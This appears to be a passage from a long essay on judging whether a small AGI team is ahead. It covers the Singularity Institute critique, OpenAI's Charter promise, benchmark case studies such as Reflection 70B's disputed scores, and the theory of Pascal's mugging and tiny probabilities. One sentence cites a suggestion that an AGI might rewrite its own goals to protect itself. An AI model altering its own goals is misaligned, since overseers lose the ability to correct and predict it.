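His larger complaint was that the Institute avoided feedback. He thought that complex plans usually fail if nobody can test them along the way, yet the Institute had passed up chances to test itself. Its stated goals were either basic, like designing a new website, or vague, like publishing more papers. Nearly any organisation can design a website, so an outsider learns almost nothing from it about who will build AGI. He enjoyed the Institute's writing on rationality but didn't think it demonstrated ability, just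 as good essays about what makes a great basketball player don't show that the writer can play.

Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, read a draft and largely agreed with the criticism of its past competence. Karnofsky counted this in the Institute's favour. An organisation that mainly wanted to look good would have been less likely to admit such failings, so the admission was better evidence than praise would have been. Muehlhauser listed recent improvements, including a strategic plan, a donor database and having several people check the bank accounts, from which a thief had taken $118,803, more than a fifth of a year's budget. He said these showed only that the Institute was reaching a basic level of competence. Although they were good evidence that the charity was better run, they were very weak evidence that it was ahead in AGI.

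Later in 2012 Muehlhauser replied that commercial products would mostly distract the Institute from its main work. He agreed that it should test itself where it could, but a forecast about the next 30 years doesn't provide quick feedback. This is a real difficulty for any team whose results lie far in the future, and it is also why an outsider's estimate of such a team stays close to the prior for so long.

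Karnofsky said how the Institute could change his mind. He would look for better achievements and endorsements, and he promised to consider up to 50,000 words of replies if the Institute's director or most of its board approved them. The replies could also lower his opinion, so the Institute had a reason to send only its best arguments.

A successful product might not have settled everything between him and the Institute's supporters. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* quotes his conclusion that he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about philosophy and how people would use AI. The philosophical questions included how to act on low probabilities and how to judge arguments that depend on many things being true. A speech recognition program could have shown that the team was talented, but it couldn't have settled those questions.

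### When the research is secret

The Institute's staff were wary of patents and products partly because they worried, as Wei Dai did, that published research could help someone build unsafe AGI first. Karnofsky doubted that the risk outweighed the benefits, at least in harmless areas such as translation.

If the staff were right that secrecy explains their lack of products, an outsider should hold that lack against them even less. Suppose a secretive team that is ahead has only a 5% chance of showing a product, compared with 1% for a team that isn't ahead. Seeing no product then multiplies the odds that the team is ahead by 0.95 / 0.99, which hardly changes them. But the outsider still has no evidence to raise the team's chance above the prior, because a team that isn't ahead can also cite secrecy.

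Publicly announcing a lead could also be evidence against having one, if a careful team that was ahead would usually keep quiet. Suppose 20% of teams that are ahead would announce it, and 30% of the others would claim the same. An announcement would then reduce the odds that a team is ahead to two-thirds of what they were before.

A team can prove some of its claims without publishing its methods. It can solve a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check, like a long-standing puzzle in mathematics. An outsider can write new questions and watch the team's system answer them on a computer with no internet connection. The team can also publish a digital fingerprint of a document, called a hash, and reveal the document later to prove that it existed when the hash was published. A hash is much weaker evidence if the team can publish hashes of hundreds of predictions and reveal only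 the one that came true.

These methods have drawbacks. Rivals who see a striking result learn that it is possible, so they may try harder to achieve it themselves, even if they don't know how the team did it. An examiner who sees the method has to keep it secret too. And a team that asks people to trust it with dangerous research must show that it can protect that research, which would have been hard for the Institute just after the theft.

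A harmless product is also weaker evidence that a team is ahead than it was when Karnofsky suggested it, because one engineer with AI agents can now do the work of a large team, as the Bun rewrite showed. If a quarter of the teams that aren't ahead could build an impressive product this way, seeing one would multiply the odds that a team is ahead by at most 4.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

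OpenAI has promised to act on this kind of evidence. Its 2018 Charter warns that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start helping that project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

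A team that starts at 1 in 1,000 needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 999 to reach even odds, and one that starts at 1 in 33,000 needs a ratio of about 33,000. The trigger for OpenAI's promise to stop competing is a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. This isn't exactly the same as being first, because several projects could each have such a chance. But the promise applies only to a project that is getting there before OpenAI, so OpenAI can carry on competing if it thinks it is just as close.

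The Charter doesn't name an independent judge, so OpenAI would presumably decide how close the other project was to building AGI and whether it was careful enough to deserve help. A company with investors has strong reasons to find evidence of either unconvincing.

OpenAI's promise to stop and assist still formally stands. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object if certain conditions were met. One, according to Delaware News (2025), was that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had criticised the plan, concludes that OpenAI thereby renewed the promise.

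The promise would be hard to enforce, though. The campaign notes that it would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and it isn't. OpenAI would risk legal action from the attorneys general if it ignored their conditions, but a small team that wanted OpenAI's help would first have to get the attorneys general interested. Not For Private Gain (2026) considers a different concession the most important, which is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when making safety and security decisions. That duty might support the promise if the directors saw helping a rival as a safety decision.

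OpenAI's leaders no longer emphasise the promise, and Altman's *Our principles* (2026) doesn't repeat it. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, but that could mean much less than helping a competitor win. His document doesn't withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) goes too far in concluding from the omission that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But in November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praised commercial competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. A company that believes this will probably want very strong evidence before it stops competing.

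OpenAI's promise of help could also produce false alarms, because more teams will say they are close to AGI if seeming close gets them that help. At a false alarm rate of 2%, 200 claimants would produce about four misleading demonstrations, and 1,000 would produce about 20.

### Verses AI: a claim without a test

In December 2023 Verses AI publicly asked OpenAI to keep the promise and help it, in an open letter to OpenAI's board that ran as a full-page advertisement in The New York Times. The company, whose chief scientist was the neuroscientist Karl Friston, claimed to have found a path to AGI through active inference, a theory of how brains predict the world and act on it.

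The letter gave outsiders no result to check, and OpenAI carried on competing. Friston's scientific reputation was a reason to take the theory seriously, but a respected scientist can easily be wrong about how close a theory is to a working AGI. Buying the advertisement showed only that the company was willing to spend money on it.

A year later Verses made a more specific claim, that its system, Genius, had solved all 100 of its games of Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden code, while OpenAI's o1-preview had solved 71. But Verses had chosen the game and run the contest. Mastermind is also easy for an ordinary program. In 1977 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a method that always solves the standard version within five guesses. A team with no lead could have beaten o1-preview at it, so the result should hardly change anyone's estimate of who will build AGI.

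### Reflection 70B: a claim that failed its test

Matt Shumer, who ran the small company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B in September 2024 and called it the best open model in the world. He had further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to detect and correct its own mistakes, using data from another small company, Glaive AI. He published high benchmark scores and the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

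Publishing the weights made the claim easy to check. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ran them within days and found that Reflection did worse than the version of Llama Shumer had started with. Shumer said the upload had gone wrong and gave the testers access to a private version on a server. That version did better, though not as well as he had claimed. But the testers could see only its answers, not which model produced them. Other users soon found signs that the server was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude.

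Glaive's founder denied that. In October he published his own investigation, which found that a bug in the scoring code had inflated some of the mathematics results. Whatever was on the server, the second test provided little evidence while the team controlled it. This is why a private service is weaker evidence than published weights.

### DeepSeek R1: a claim that passed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that it said was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. DeepSeek also published the weights and a paper explaining the training method. Independent testers broadly confirmed the claim, though not on every test. R1 scored 15.8% on an unpublished set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize foundation, compared with 20.5% for o1 on its lowest setting. Researchers at Berkeley also reproduced part of the training method in a small model for about $30.

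DeepSeek's costs were much harder to check, because nobody can tell what a model cost by running it. The company had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, but that figure left out earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. An outsider who took it as the price of the whole project would have greatly overestimated how many small teams could compete.

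R1 was strong evidence that DeepSeek could build a leading kind of model, but not that it was ahead, because OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier and by December had announced results for a better model, o3. DeepSeek also had a hedge fund behind it, thousands of chips and a long list of researchers, so it wasn't a tiny team. Even so, R1's release is a useful standard for smaller teams, because outsiders could check for themselves what the model could do.

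### A real result with the wrong explanation

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, released in 2025 by the Singapore startup Sapient Intelligence, is a harder case. It has only 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading language model. Sapient reported that it solved about 40% of a public set of ARC puzzles, more than some much larger models. The company credited a design loosely inspired by the brain, in which one part plans slowly and another calculates quickly.

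ARC Prize tested the model on its hidden puzzles in August 2025. The model scored 32%, lower than on the public set but still impressive for its size. It scored only 2% on the harder second version of the puzzles.

The testers then changed one part of the system at a time. When they replaced the two-part design with an ordinary one of similar size, the score hardly fell. Much of the performance came from letting the model refine its answer repeatedly. It also depended on training with the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, so the model had learned more about those particular puzzles than about solving puzzles in general.

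An outsider who had only repeated the test would have confirmed the score and might then have funded the team for the wrong reason. Only the further experiments, which were possible because Sapient had published its code, showed that the design Sapient was proudest of contributed little. A small team's advantage over other small teams can also disappear very quickly. Later that year, a single researcher at Samsung used a simpler design with about a quarter as many parameters and got a slightly higher score on the public puzzles.

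Willison's check on the Bun rewrite in 2026 had a similar limit. He couldn't tell from the program on his computer how much of the work the AI had done without help.

### Which evidence is hardest to fake

The ranking below runs from the easiest evidence to fake to the hardest. The order is a judgement, and a particular case can differ.

| Evidence | How a team that isn't ahead could produce it |
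|---|---|
| Its own announcement | By writing one |
| An endorsement or investment | By impressing someone who hasn't tested its work |
| A demonstration that the team designs and runs | By choosing an easy task or showing only its best attempt |
| A high score on a public test | By training on the questions or marking the answers wrongly |
| A product that people keep using | By building it on a model rented from a large lab |
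| A high score on hidden questions, answered over the internet | By passing the questions to a better model |
| A high score on hidden questions, on a computer the examiner controls | By being good at that kind of question and little else |
| A result that a competitor reproduces from the team's description | By finding something real that doesn't lead to AGI |

An endorsement can be much stronger evidence if the endorser has run a good test. The strength of a product as evidence depends on what it does and whether it works without anyone else's model.

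The strongest evidence that a small team is ahead is a competitor reproducing its result, but then the competitor has the result too. A team worried about safety may have given its method to the people it hoped to beat. The best compromise for such a team is probably a hidden test on a disconnected computer, run by someone who agrees in advance to report the outcome whether or not it is flattering.

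Even that test can't show whether anyone else has a better system, because it measures only the team's. Suppose a donor is 83% sure that a small team has a system better than any public model, but thinks there is an even chance that some large lab has an unreleased model that is better still. Then the chance that the team is ahead is only about 42%. The donor could ask the large labs to run the same test on their unreleased models, but they would have little reason to agree.

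## Can very high stakes make up for a low probability?

Without a test like that, a small team's chance of being ahead may stay well below 1%. Some of the Singularity Institute's supporters thought this hardly mattered. Suppose a donation raises humanity's chance of surviving AGI by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, it saves 8,000 lives on average, and far more if future generations count.

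Karnofsky rejected this argument in 2012, as did the Institute's most prominent people.

### The danger and the donation

Karnofsky had already given his reasons in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). In the comments on the LessWrong version, Yudkowsky wrote that he had told his colleagues "over and over" to stop arguing from a small probability of a large impact, and that anyone who couldn't argue for at least a medium probability "shouldn't bother". He thought the argument was a way of shutting down debate, because if any probability is enough, however small, no objection can matter. People who try to shut down a debate probably expect to lose ground if it continues.

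Yudkowsky didn't think he needed the argument. He considered AI a "screaming emergency" and thought that any sensible plan for the world's philanthropy would spend $10 million a year on Friendly AI. In his conversation with Karnofsky, Tallinn likewise put the chance of dying from an AGI disaster "in double digits".

Those estimates measure the danger, but a donor also needs to know how likely a particular team is to reduce it. That probability can be tiny even if a catastrophe is nearly certain. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had never given a probability for the Institute's own success. Another asked what people should do if they thought that probability was small.

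Yudkowsky told them to look for something else with a medium chance of helping. If they found nothing, he said, they should work out who seemed most competent and gamble that more money would lead to something interesting. He compared the field to a global financial sector with a budget of $600,000 a year, which would also seem not worth expanding. This is a fair argument for putting more money into a neglected problem, but it isn't evidence that any one team is likely to build AGI first.

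Karnofsky suggested that donors determined to reduce such risks could instead put their money in a fund reserved for that purpose and wait for a better organisation. The money would still be available, and the Institute would have a reason to improve.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating website BeerAdvocate used a formula that accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. By the same formula, the restaurant with three reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 would score 4.70.

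Karnofsky wanted donors to treat estimates of a charity's value in the same way. Suppose experience suggests that the value of one's actions follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a donation is worth X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. By Bayes' rule, the donor should expect it to be worth

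X / (1 + s²)

If the estimate is 10 and the error is 0.5, the donation is worth 8. With an error of 1 it is worth 5, and with an error of 10 only about 0.1. (Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.)

Larger claims tend to have larger errors. If s is as large as X, the formula becomes X / (1 + X²), so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Beyond a certain point, a larger claim lowers the estimated value of a donation. Karnofsky contrasted this with the usual cautious approach of assuming a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless. That approach still values a claim of 1 million at 100, whereas his formula values it at one-millionth.

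This result depends on the bell curve, which gives a value above 10 a prior probability of less than 1 in 10²³. The philosopher Toby Ord replied at GiveWell that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution was right for such extreme cases. A LessWrong commenter made a similar point about all-or-nothing claims, which are nearly always worth 0 and very occasionally worth the full amount claimed, X. If the chance of the full amount is one in a million, the claim's expected value is X divided by a million, which keeps growing as X grows.

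Yudkowsky objected to the averaging itself. He argued that if a careful estimate falls ten standard deviations from what one expected, either the estimate or the expectation is probably wrong, and one should find out which.

Karnofsky's formula doesn't rule out all work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable). A LessWrong post argued this in 2013, and Karnofsky said he had never thought otherwise. In his view, a vast possible benefit doesn't disqualify a charity, but the charity still needs a strong case that it will make a difference. The formula allows for this, since good evidence makes s small. For example, astronomers can calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth from its orbit, so a donor can take even a small probability seriously. Karnofsky called reducing the risk of global catastrophes "a relatively high-potential cause".

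A small team's chance of building AGI first is much harder to estimate. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) compares two ways to win $100. One is a coin toss. The other pays if a business you know very little about goes public. You guess that this is 60% likely, then lower your estimate to 50% to be safe. Both bets have an expected value of $50, but the 50% for the business is much less reliable than the 50% for the coin.

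The computer scientist Nick Szabo calls such cases "Pascal's scams". By simple arithmetic, a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion justifies nearly $1 million worth of effort. Szabo objects that low estimates like this usually come from poor information. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the same prize justifies only $10,000 worth of effort. The estimate that a small AGI team has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in a million chance of success is also low and based on poor information.

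### Pascal's mugging and Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky devised Pascal's mugging in 2007. In EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. However unlikely you think it is that he can do this, he can name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Unlike Pascal's wager about God, the story involves no infinite rewards.

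Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) explains why this is hard to escape. A common way to set priors is to halve a claim's probability for every extra bit of information needed to describe it, so a 20-bit claim starts at about one in a million. But a short description can specify a very large number. A googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros. Including a googolplex in the mugger's claim therefore lowers the claim's probability far less than it raises its value.

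Yudkowsky thought this problem arose only with numbers of that size. In Nick Bostrom's version, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) dates to 2009, the mugger offers a quintillion (10¹⁸) days of happiness. That offer didn't trouble Yudkowsky, because he was willing to put the probability that a stranger has magic powers below one in a quintillion. He regretted that people had started calling any high-stakes charity appeal Pascal's mugging. By his definition, a team with a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone doesn't qualify, though Karnofsky used the term more broadly.

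One way to resist the mugger is to make the prior shrink in proportion to the claimed impact. If the prior probability that you can save N people is about 1 in N, a bigger promise doesn't raise the expected number of people saved.

Yudkowsky's essay shows what can go wrong when a prior is extremely low. The mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and you still refuse to pay, because you started with a probability of one in a googolplex that he was telling the truth. Nobody can take in enough evidence in a lifetime to overcome that, and even a hallucination of the whole scene would be more likely. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons this way a "Pascal's Muggle", after the Harry Potter word for people without magic.

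A few days later, a colleague shows you some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. They imply that our descendants could support a googolplex people. People on Earth today could then affect all of them, so the prior meant to protect you from con artists would make you reject the equations too, despite the evidence for them.

### Hanson's leverage penalty

Robin Hanson gave the shrinking prior a better justification. Only a few people can ever decide the fate of a very large population, so a randomly chosen person is very unlikely to be one of them. Yudkowsky calls this a "leverage penalty".

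He applied the penalty to humanity. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived, and he guessed that the part of the universe we can reach might one day support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. The prior probability of being one of the few early humans on whom all of that depends is around 10⁻⁶⁸. But looking around a room on Earth gives you enough evidence to overcome that prior, because hardly anyone else in the history of such a universe would see the same things. So at this scale, the penalty doesn't stop you from believing that you are one of those early humans.

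The step from being human to being decisive is much smaller. Yudkowsky supposed that perhaps 10,000 people would make a major contribution to whatever project saves the future. That is one in 10 million of everyone who has lived, which is an ordinary improbability. He also warned against dismissing all evidence of your own importance because deluded people think they are important too, since you could then never find out if you really were important.

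An AGI team still needs evidence that distinguishes it from other teams that expect to decide everyone's future. Counting those teams already gives the team a low prior, so a donor shouldn't also apply the leverage penalty.

The penalty also means that a team can't strengthen its case by claiming to affect more people. Suppose the mugger's display in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is lying. Paying him is then worth about a billion lives, whether he promises to save a googolplex people or vastly more. The penalty cancels out the size of the promise, so the value of paying him depends only on the strength of the evidence.

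Yudkowsky was uneasy about handing over the five dollars while claiming to believe that the mugger was almost certainly lying. He thought he would actually conclude from the hole in the sky that his prior had been wrong. Someone with well-judged priors should almost never see strong evidence for a claim they had given a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

The penalty isn't enough by itself either. If the mugger offers to save N people and you think he has a 1 in N chance of doing it, paying him five dollars saves one life on average, which is a bargain. Yudkowsky therefore combined this penalty with the one for complexity. He still considered the problem open, and thought applying these lessons to real charities was probably a bad idea.

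Other critics object that one should decide what to believe before deciding what to do, and not choose beliefs to avoid an embarrassing decision. Hanson's counting argument is a partial answer, since it would be a reason to doubt the mugger even if he had not asked for five dollars.

Some people explain the refusal to pay without any special prior, by arguing that paying muggers attracts more of them. Yudkowsky replied that a big enough promise would outweigh that drawback too, unless you already thought the promise extremely unlikely to be true. But real donors do have to worry about the incentives they create. GiveWell feared that if donors simply gave to whichever charity had the highest estimated value, charities would announce grand aims and disclose as little as possible about their work.

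### Reckless or timid

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that no rule for handling tiny probabilities is free of unpleasant consequences. The problem appears in a series of trades. Suppose you can certainly save one life, and someone offers to double the number of lives in return for cutting the chance of success by a tenth. A 90% chance of saving two people seems better, so you accept. Then you get the same offer again, and again:

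| Trades accepted | Lives saved if it works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | 3% |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 1 in 38,000 |
| 200 | 10⁶⁰ | 1 in 1.4 billion |

Each trade raises the expected number of lives by 80%, but if you accept them all, you give up a guaranteed rescue for a less than one-in-a-billion chance of a much larger one. Beckstead and Thomas call a rule "reckless" if following it means accepting any chance, however small, for a large enough reward. Under a "timid" rule, you at some point turn down an enormous improvement because the chance of success is slightly lower. The only other option is to prefer each new offer to the one before it but still prefer the first to the last, which is inconsistent.

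Capping the value of outcomes is one way of being timid. Suppose no outcome can be worth more than 100 and saving everyone alive today is worth 99. Someone who was certain to save them would turn down a 98% chance of saving a trillion times as many people, because that chance is worth at most 98. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* suggests that an AGI might rewrite its own goals for a similar reason, to protect itself from Pascal's mugging.

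In an interview, Yudkowsky told the mathematician John Baez that even a good chance of saving many more species could hardly compete with a tiny chance of saving intelligent life. (Karnofsky cited the same interview as evidence that Yudkowsky rejected the tiny-chance argument, so Yudkowsky's position wasn't always clear.) Baez replied in the comments on *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer* that he might still choose a high chance of doing a little good, such as teaching mathematics, and that neither choice need be irrational. Someone objected that anyone who chooses consistently is maximising the expected value of something. Baez answered that the theorem behind this claim assumes a known list of options that one can rank, and that people making a big decision like changing careers don't have such a list.

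Tarsney (2018) looks for a middle way in *Exceeding Expectations*. His rule requires you to choose an option only if it gives you at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. When you consider gambles alone, this leaves many of them undecided. But people are very unsure how much value there is in the rest of the world, and once Tarsney includes that uncertainty, the rule requires many of the gambles that have a higher expected value. It doesn't require them when the advantage comes from a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff. The rule therefore allows a donor to either take or turn down a very long shot.

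### The break-even probability

If supporting a team could also do harm, a donor doesn't have to settle whether very high stakes can make up for a low probability, because higher stakes make the harm more serious too.

Let q be the probability that a small team is ahead. Suppose that if it is, support raises its chance of being first by 10 percentage points, and that it is 20 points safer than its rivals. By the relative rule, the overall chance of a safe outcome rises by 2 points. If the team isn't ahead, support only feeds the race, for example by funding published research that its rivals use, and lowers the chance of a safe outcome by 0.01 points. The support does more good than harm when

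q × 2 > (1 − q) × 0.01

which is true when q is above 0.01 / 2.01, or about 0.5%.

A small team with no evidence in its favour is below that, even with a prior of 1 in 1,000. The next table shows how many percentage points support changes the chance of a safe outcome by, before and after the two test results that raised a team's odds by factors of 50 and 100.

| Prior | No evidence | After the first result | After both results |
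|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −0.008 | +0.09 | +1.7 |
| 1 in 33,000 | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.25 |
| 1 in 1 million | −0.010 | −0.010 | 0.00 |

To reach the break-even point, the first team needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5, the second needs 165 and the third needs 5,000.

The stakes don't change whether supporting a team helps or hurts on average. To convert percentage points into lives, a donor multiplies both sides of the inequality by the number of lives that depend on a safe outcome, and that number cancels. With 8 billion lives at stake, supporting the 1 in 1,000 team before any tests loses about 640,000 lives on average. If a thousand times as many lives depend on the outcome, the average loss is about 640 million, so higher stakes make funding this team worse.

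The break-even point depends on the 2 and the 0.01, and both are guesses. Suppose the donor's money would raise the leading team's chance of being first by only 1 point instead of 10. Support then adds 0.2 points if the team is ahead, and the break-even probability rises to 0.01 / 0.21, or 4.8%. The 1 in 1,000 team is almost exactly at that level after its first result. The 1 in 33,000 team is above it after both results, at 13%, but the one-in-a-million team is now far below it.

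High stakes are a good reason to pay for tests, though. For example, a donor could test the 1 in 1,000 team before it has any results, again assuming the 2-point gain. Half of the teams that are ahead would pass the first test, along with 1% of the others. If the donor funds the team only if it passes, the chance of a safe outcome rises by 0.0009 points on average. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is about 72,000 lives, before counting the cost of the test. The more lives are at stake, the more a donor should be willing to spend on finding out whether the team is ahead.

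### When the alternative is an ordinary charity

The stakes matter again if the money could go to something that doesn't affect AGI. Suppose a donor has $1 million, which an ordinary charity would use to save 200 lives. If the small team has a 1% chance of being ahead, supporting it raises the chance of a safe outcome by about 0.01 percentage points. That saves about 800,000 lives in expectation, even counting only people alive today, so the team is a far better choice than the charity. If the team's chance of being ahead is 0.1%, supporting it does harm on average, so it is a far worse choice than the charity however high the stakes are.

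Now suppose the team works in secret and is so small that supporting it can't intensify the race. With a one-in-a-million chance of being ahead, the support saves 160 lives on average, slightly fewer than the charity. But if the donor also counts future people, and there are a thousand times as many of them, supporting the team is worth about 160,000 lives, far more than the charity. In this case the stakes make up for the low probability, but this is also where the tiny-chance argument is most tempting, because someone can always imagine a larger future.

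But ordinary charity may affect the distant future too. In 2010 a commenter at GiveWell argued that everyday good works add to the world's resources and skills, and that work on existential risk has to improve humanity's chances of survival by more than those good works do. The post on the Baez interview similarly argues that wars and climate change have some influence on whether humanity survives.

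Suppose the charity's $1 million raises the chance of a safe outcome by one in 10 billion, and the secretive team raises it by one in 50 million. The team's effect is 200 times as large, so its advantage can't exceed 200-fold however many future people there are. If the charity instead raises the chance by one in 10 million, it is the better choice however high the stakes are. Nobody can measure effects this small. Karnofsky's adjustment would shrink both guesses to almost nothing, so the donor's decision would depend on the 200 lives.
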